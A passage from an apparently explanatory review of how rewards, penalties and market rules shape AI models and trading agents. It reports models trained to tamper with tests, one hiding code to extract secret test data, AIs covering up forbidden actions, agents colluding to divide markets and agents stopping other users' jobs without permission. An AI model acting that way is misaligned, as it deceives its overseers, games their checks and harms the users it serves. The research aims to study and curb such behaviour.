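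Rewarding a model for cheating strengthens the effect of its beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to tamper with the tests. After this training, the average effect on short tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Adding more kinds of training tasks may not help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward.

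The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Models with safety training may behave differently. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, although that would not easily explain why the gap widened between early and late snapshots.

### Training values directly

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared different kinds of alignment training in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about the constitution in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. In these experiments, the lessons about ethics carried over to different situations.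 Rewarding the measured behaviour by training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

This success may not be typical. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results from having AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. But every problem had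 a public benchmark to train against, so the study doesn't show how well such training works for behaviour that nobody knows how to measure.

Training for values usually involves rewards too, so a model may learn to please the grader instead of the values. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. If reward-seeking grows as they expect, developers may find it harder to teach values late in training than early.

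### When a fine weakens a norm

Incentives can also damage values that an agent already has. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late pick-ups there rose until they had about doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

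The formula $g > qd + v$ can reproduce this result. Suppose a parent gains 5 from being late but loses 6 to guilt, so they come on time. The centre then introduces a fine of 3, which they are certain to pay, and their guilt drops to 1. The fine and guilt now total 4, so they come late. If the centre removes the fine but the guilt doesn't return, they have even less reason to come on time. A fine above 4 would have kept them on time, but only while it was in force.

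Tests on AI models provide only indirect evidence on this finding. The late o3 snapshot's honesty depended more on reward than the early snapshot's, which is what we would expect if rewards had displaced a norm. However, even the early snapshot often broke its promise before it read any documents, so it may not have had much of a norm to displace.

Rewarding a model for obvious cheating can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. This permission seems to protect the model's other norms, whereas letting parents pay to be late seems to have weakened a norm. In both cases, how people or models interpret a reward or penalty may matter as well as its size. A closer test of the day-care effect would take a model that already keeps its promises,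 penalise it for breaking them, then remove the penalty and see whether it still keeps them.

### Is there any self-interest to work with?

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentives designed for people will work on AI agents. A bonus motivates an employee who wants money, but an AI agent may have no comparable self-interest. A developer could try to build it in, but Kolt warns that this might make alignment worse. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that an AI that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

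The doubt about self-interest applies more to payments than to training. Training doesn't require a model to want anything beforehand, and the o3 experiment suggests that training can make a model care about its grader's approval. There is much less reason to think that a deployed model wants credits or cash. A developer can program or train software to make a profit in a market, but then has to make sure that profit and good service coincide.

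Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A customer-service agent that misstates company policy when it meets an unfamiliar question lacks competence, whereas a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motivation. A bonus won't give the agent the knowledge it is missing. Incentives can still help a model recognise its limits. Agarwal and colleagues' coder, for example, learned from them to skip tasks it would probably have failed.

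Some recent failures don't look like incompetence. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model hid code in its submissions to extract information about secret tests. Improving a model's skills would make such behaviour more effective without making it less common.

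### Offering an AI system a deal

If an AI system has aims of its own, people might be able to bargain with it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property and enforce contracts, which would give them something to gain from peace with humans. Potham's proposals for credible deals, which address how to convince an AI that a lab will keep its word, take a similar approach.

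Suppose an AI has a hidden aim and thinks it has a 10% chance of achieving something worth 100 to it by acting secretly. If it loses nothing by failing, acting secretly is worth 10. If the AI trusts the developer completely, an offer worth 15 for revealing the aim is better. But if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will keep the promise, the offer is worth 7.5 and the AI stays quiet, so the developer would have to offer more than 20.

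Oliver's warning about conflicts of interest applies less here, because this AI already has a conflict of interest and the deal only reveals it. But an AI with no hidden aim could claim to have one in order to collect the payment. The developer could guard against this by paying only for evidence she can check, such as a working demonstration of how the AI evaded a monitor. Even then, a reward for revealing weaknesses might encourage an AI to create some, just as a reward for catching errors can encourage a solver and an auditor to stage them.

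The deal also has to offer something the AI wants, and that may be impossible. An AI that wants to make scientific discoveries might accept computing time, but the developer would have to refuse one that wants control over its own training.

### Building moral limits into a system's own costs

In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes using incentives inside a single AI system. Chai compares today's training methods to a city without property rights, where police officers must supervise every transaction. In a better-designed city, most people behave well because cooperation leaves them better off than conflict. Chai wants to divide an AI system into parts that compete for computing power, and to arrange the competition so that each part does best by behaving well.

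The proposed system has five parts, which handle exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Suppose it could satisfy a user with little effort by making up an answer. The knowledge part detects that the answer contradicts its records and penalizes the adaptation part, which allowed the shortcut. The rules part penalizes the exploration part, which generated the content. Penalized parts get less computing power in later rounds, so fabrication gradually becomes a worse option than honest work.

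Some values, such as dignity, are hard to express as a price. Chai replies that a system can protect them through its structure instead. For example, the rules part could always have some power to restrain exploration, and every part could be guaranteed at least 5% of the computing power. This fixed minimum keeps the rules part from disappearing just because it rarely helps with a task.

People would choose the parts, set the initial strength of the links between them, and watch how the balance changed. If the rules part's share of computing power kept falling towards its minimum, for instance, they could intervene before the system did anything harmful. This could be an advantage over judging answers one at a time, but only if the parts keep doing the jobs their designer gave them. Training might lead the reasoning part to store its own facts or make its own rules, and people could then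 learn little from the shares.

Chai acknowledges several other weaknesses. The parts might settle into giving bland answers that cost little and upset nobody, much as Agarwal and colleagues' solver learned to abstain on almost every task when it trained alone. The design doesn't determine which values to protect, and it needs permanent human oversight. Chai also expects ordinary training on human feedback to remain necessary. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows whether the costs would build up as it describes.

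The charges also depend on detecting dishonest answers. On a subject where the system has no records, the knowledge part would have nothing to compare an answer with, so no charge, however high, would make honesty the better option.

A more basic problem is that these costs mainly reflect damage to the system itself. Chai argues that fabricating answers corrupts a system's own knowledge and so harms its future performance. But a system could keep accurate records for its own use and still lie to the user. None of its parts would then be harmed, and the user's loss would be an externality of the system's internal market. To charge for that loss, the designer would need a way to detect the deception.

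## How do markets of language-model agents perform, and which rules help?

Chai's proposal concerns a market inside one AI system. Several research groups have run markets between systems, in which language models with different owners buy, sell or share things. These markets often wasted much of the possible gain, although some simple rules helped a lot.

### Repeating a classic auction

In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people traded in a double auction. A trade happened as soon as two offers met. Each person knew only their own price limit, but prices soon settled near the level at which supply equals demand. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026).

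Their market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. A buyer's limit was the most it should pay, and a seller's was the least it should accept. Given these limits, supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades. In each of five rounds, agents took turns in random order to make offers, for up to 300 turns. The table gives averages over ten runs for each model.

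| Traders | Standard deviation of prices around $2.00, round 1 | Same, round 5 | Trades in round 5 | Share of possible gains in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Smith's experiment | 24 cents | 7 cents | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55 cents | 23 cents | 6.2 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49 cents | 56 cents | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 cents | 31 cents | 3.5 | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, improved steadily, as people did. Most agents beat the best existing offer by one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best asking price is $2.50, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes about 100 turns, a third of the round, for a single trade. Longer rounds, or a rule that each new offer must beat the last by at least ten cents, might therefore produce more trades,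 but Struski and colleagues tested neither.

Much simpler traders have done well in this kind of auction. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced people with programs that made random offers, except that no buyer could bid above its value and no seller could ask for less than its cost. The programs achieved close to 100% of the possible gains, and Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure rather than from its traders' intelligence.

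Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute this. In their comparison, prices among the random programs varied about five times as much as prices among people, and did not settle. They also argue that the restriction is not really a market rule. An organiser can stop a buyer from spending money it doesn't have, but can't stop it from paying more than it values the item, because only the buyer knows that value. Gode and Sunder built a kind of rationality into the programs by making them refuse to trade at a loss, and without it the programs did not trade efficiently.

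Even so, the comparison helps explain what went wrong with the language models. Traders in this auction have to refuse bad trades and make acceptable offers before time runs out. The random programs made acceptable offers by chance, because a random offer often closes the whole gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. GPT-5.4 agents held out for the best possible price and often made no trade.

### Price wars and fake sellers

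*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates two markets that fail in different ways. In the first, five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Customers look at a few firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves for good.

When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt. They undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and the survivors then charged about three and a half times the unit cost. The firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and charged about twice the unit cost.

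To reduce bankruptcies, the researchers told some firms to keep their prices above cost and not to follow competitors down. This helped less when customers compared more firms, because a firm that wasn't the cheapest then lost more business. When each customer saw only one firm, three such firms out of five were enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or below for all three models. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT-5.4 firms still failed when three firms held their prices, and Gemini became stable only when all five did. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed whatever the researchers tried.

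This remedy also looks a lot like a cartel, since it works by getting competitors not to undercut one another. In the stable runs, prices were between 1.45 and 2.69 times the unit cost. Some of this markup was necessary, because a firm has to charge about $1.33 to cover its overheads if 30 customers a day each buy one unit and are spread evenly across firms. But some customers paid twice that. Karten and colleagues judge markets by a score that includes firms' survival and profits but not the prices customers pay.

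The second market has 12 sellers of used cars and 12 buyers. One dishonest operator runs several of the sellers and describes bad cars as good ones. Buyers rate sellers after each purchase. When fewer than 30% of the recent ratings for one of the operator's sellers are positive, the operator replaces that seller with a new identity, which starts with a rating of 80%.

The operator took less than 5% of the revenue when it ran three of the 12 sellers, and 10-17% when it ran nine. With nine, buyers also made about 40% fewer bids because they had become suspicious, which hurt honest sellers too. Telling buyers to check prices, descriptions and ratings against one another reduced the operator's share by about 30% in a test with six fake sellers. The rating rule made the fraud easier, because a new identity always had a better rating than the one it replaced. If newcomers started at 30%, the operator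 would gain nothing by switching identities, but honest newcomers would find it harder to sell. The researchers did not test this change.

Training a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in both markets improved its results. When it ran the firms that held their prices, the share of other firms that survived rose from 0% to 68%. As a car buyer, it detected 92% of the fake sellers' listings, up from 88%. Its overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, ahead of a model 45 times its size (0.72), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.60) and GPT-5.4 (0.38). However, it was the only one of these models trained in the test markets, and its training rewarded much of what the score measures. It also practised only against a fixed model, so it might do worse against sellers that adapt to it.

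### Agents that hire one another

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studied a market in which 25 agents hired one another to do tasks. The agents used five different models, and each had one of five skills, such as coding or handling documents. Each agent received tasks from its owner but had to hire another agent to do them. Contractors submitted sealed bids with a price and a plan. After seeing the finished work, the employer could pay anything from half the agreed price to all of it, and later bidders could see the employer's payment record. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

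The researchers compared this market with a version in which agents did their own tasks. Trade raised the surplus from each completed task (its value minus the cost of computation) by 58%. It also reduced inequality in the agents' wealth. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without. This is good evidence that trade among specialists beats having each agent do everything itself, but it doesn't show that the market would beat a coordinator who sent each task to an agent with the right skill.

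Agents also used so much computation on trading (bidding, choosing and evaluating) that contracts for single tasks weren't viable, so each contract covered ten similar tasks.

Payment was the market's main weakness. Employers underpaid for 14% of the adequate work they received. For work that scored between 0 and 0.5 out of 1, pay was only weakly related to quality. Agents that paid well tended to end up richer, which suggests reputation had some effect, although richer agents can also afford to pay more.

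Liu and colleagues then changed the rules one at a time. Telling agents which model they were dealing with made them trade mostly with agents that used the same model, but it did not improve the work or make agents wealthier. Replacing agents six times as fast made the work worse and the agents poorer. Instructing agents to be honest did not consistently reduce payment problems.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

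Agents also share resources that have no price. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested four such cases. Researchers shared a nightly budget for running AI models, programmers shared machines that check code before a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups shared a food order or a booking. In each case, the experiment compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results. The first two rows give the share of the best possible result, and the last gives the share of urgent patients the clinic booked in time while also rebooking anyone displaced to make room.

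| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI models | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Code-checking machines | 92% | 81% | Not given |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 81% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

As the number of agents sharing the AI budget rose from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than others, so a designer who looked only at total value would have encouraged it.

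Simple rule changes closed much of the gap. For the AI budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, they told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call. This raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%.

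In the group orders, agents often paid before reading a message about what someone wanted. The researchers repeated failed runs with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these repeated runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated unchanged. Giving one lead agent control of the payment made almost no difference (47%).

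None of these experiments charged agents for what they used, so we can't tell from them whether a price would have worked better than a lead agent. A price would have let users with urgent jobs outbid the others. But an auction works only if agents bid, and in the largest teams most Sonnet 5 agents never acted.

### Trading for real people

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials with human participants. In Project Swap, agents traded books for 201 people. On a scale based on people's own rankings of the books, the participants ended up at 0.55, when 0.89 was possible. The agents' imprecise understanding of what people wanted accounted for 85% of this 0.34 shortfall, and everything else, including the trading rules, accounted for about 0.05.

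In Project Deal, the same bike sold for $38 when the small model Claude Haiku handled the sale and for $65 when the larger Claude Opus did. But participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 out of 7. People with weaker agents may therefore lose money without realising it, so market designers can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

### Fines for dividing a market

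Rules can also change what agents gain from behaving badly. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose subtracting a public sanction $S_i$ from the payoff of any agent $i$ that breaks a rule:

$$u_i^{\text{new}}(a) = u_i(a) - S_i(a).$$

Here $a$ lists what all the agents do. If the sanction is larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking the rule, no agent that expects the others to comply will break it. This is a Pigouvian tax with a published list of offences and penalties. Someone has to detect violations, judge them and impose the sanction. As in Becker's model, the sanction has to be larger if some violators escape detection.

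That paper is only an argument, but Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, report an experiment. Two firms each make two goods, and decide how much of each to produce without talking to each other. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply. The experiment builds on an earlier study, in which unit costs were 40 and 50 and the price of a good was 100 minus half the number of units for sale. With those numbers, the firms can do the following:

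| | Firms compete | Each firm makes only its cheaper good |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each good | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round at its customers' expense. A fine of 35% of the round's profit, or 630, would be enough to deter this if the chance of being fined is above 56%. A fine of 100% would be enough if the chance is above 20%.

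The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in pairs of the same model and pairs of different models. They compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion, the second banned it in the firms' instructions, and the third used a program that checked for signs of it, such as one firm dominating a good. The program first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn back their good standing.

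Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with the fines. The fines reduced average collusion for every pair of models. The ban didn't reliably reduce collusion, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The program imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

This is the best evidence here that penalties can change how language models trade, but the researchers measured collusion by the same two behaviours the program penalised, specialising and dominating a good. Firms might have learned to avoid both while still keeping prices high. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may explain part of that.

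Signs of collusion can also appear when firms compete honestly. The program counted a fined firm's market as recovered only once the larger firm's share of a good was below about 77%. If the cheaper firm's cost in the example were 20 instead of 40, that firm would have 85% of the market through honest competition. High prices don't prove collusion either, because, as Struski and colleagues point out, language models may fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding.

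### Paying for results

In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that depends on what sellers have delivered. In their simulation, an agent for each of 100 websites writes a short description of it. A user's agent reads the descriptions and decides which sites to ask for documents. The researchers replayed 9,771 real search requests and let a tenth of the sites keep rewriting their descriptions to attract more requests. Over 60 days of activity, those sites gained 49% more exposure, while the user's agent chose slightly worse sites than before.

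Under the new rule, the platform adds evidence of relevant past successes to a site's description. It also withholds a request from a site that has rewritten its description if the user's agent has chosen that site at least twice for similar requests without using its documents. The user's agent then chose better sites than it had before any rewriting began, and the share of unsupported claims in the descriptions fell by 44%. The sites that had rewritten their descriptions kept most of their extra exposure.

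All the agents in this test used the same model, and the list of sites never changed. In an open market, a site could avoid the penalty by re-registering under a new name, because the platform withholds requests only from sites that have changed their original descriptions. The rule would need the same protection against false identities as the used-car market.

Chen and colleagues tested ways of paying for information in a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on whether organisations would release certain datasets. A sponsor paid a monitor to report relevant news. When the sponsor paid for each report, the monitor repeated old news, and wrongly settled bets rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation. Paying only for new evidence avoided this.

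They also found that a rule's value can depend on the other rules. Making it as easy as possible to trade at a fair price improved the market a lot if the designer did it first, but not at all if she had already fixed everything else. Designing the rules together raised their measure of market performance by 79% compared with tuning each one separately. One of the interactions they had predicted before the experiment did not appear.

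### Order rules and mediators

In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) want designers to start with a market's most basic rules, such as which orders go first and when two orders match. Suppose a seller has offered a share for $10 when news arrives that makes it worth $12. In a standard exchange, which handles orders one at a time, the fastest buyer makes $2, so traders compete to be fast. If the exchange instead collects orders for a short time and handles them together, speed matters much less, because several buyers can bid for the share and push its price towards $12.

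Inverso and colleagues propose writing such rules mathematically, so that a designer can prove, for example, that the market never leaves two compatible orders unmatched. Such proofs can't rule out manipulation by traders. The paper argues for the approach but doesn't test it with AI agents.

Another possible rule is to offer agents a mediator, a third party that players can choose to let act for them. In Conitzer's example, two selfish cars both play Aggressive and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by playing Defensive. Suppose a mediator promises to play Defensive for both cars if both sign up, but to play Aggressive for a car that signs up alone. If both sign up, each gets 3. A car that leaves can get only 1, so neither has a reason to leave, and nobody has to pay a fine. However, both cars staying out is also an equilibrium, and the scheme works only if the mediator keeps its promise.

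The lead agents that Paliskara and colleagues added to their teams are related to mediators, but users' agents could not choose whether to have one. The experiments show that a lead can help, but they did not test whether agents with competing interests would agree to appoint one.

### Who makes the rules?

Whoever runs a market may not want the rules that are best for its users. In the example with two firms, a platform that takes 10% of sales earns 929 per round if the firms compete and 840 if they divide the market, so it has a reason to stop them from dividing it. A platform that takes 10% of profits earns 289 if they compete and 360 if they divide the market, so it has a reason to let them. If it also keeps the fines, it gains whenever it fines a firm, whether or not the firm broke the rules.

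Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues address part of this problem by publishing the rules in advance and recording every penalty in a log that the operator can't alter. Outsiders can then check whether the operator followed its own rules, but they still need a way to change unfair rules. The researchers also cite Affonso (2026), which found that platforms and sellers can learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents without agreeing to do so. The platform that is supposed to protect buyers then profits from their agents' mistakes.

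An operator with no stake in the outcome still has to choose rules that affect who benefits. In a version of the prediction market with Claude agents, paying for new evidence instead of for each report raised the advantage of people represented by the stronger model from 2.9 to 12.5 per run, although the 2.9 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Paying for new evidence, which made the market more accurate, may therefore also have made it more unequal.

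Some shared resources have no operator. Paliskara and colleagues warn that users' agents may interact where nobody has the authority to appoint a lead or give every agent the same instructions.

If a market has an operator, Chen and colleagues would let it pursue a stated goal for the whole market only if no person ends up worse off than under a reference, such as the existing market. The operator would still choose the goal and might choose the reference too. A seller who receives $38 for a bike usually can't see what they would have got under the reference, so someone independent would have to work that out for each person.
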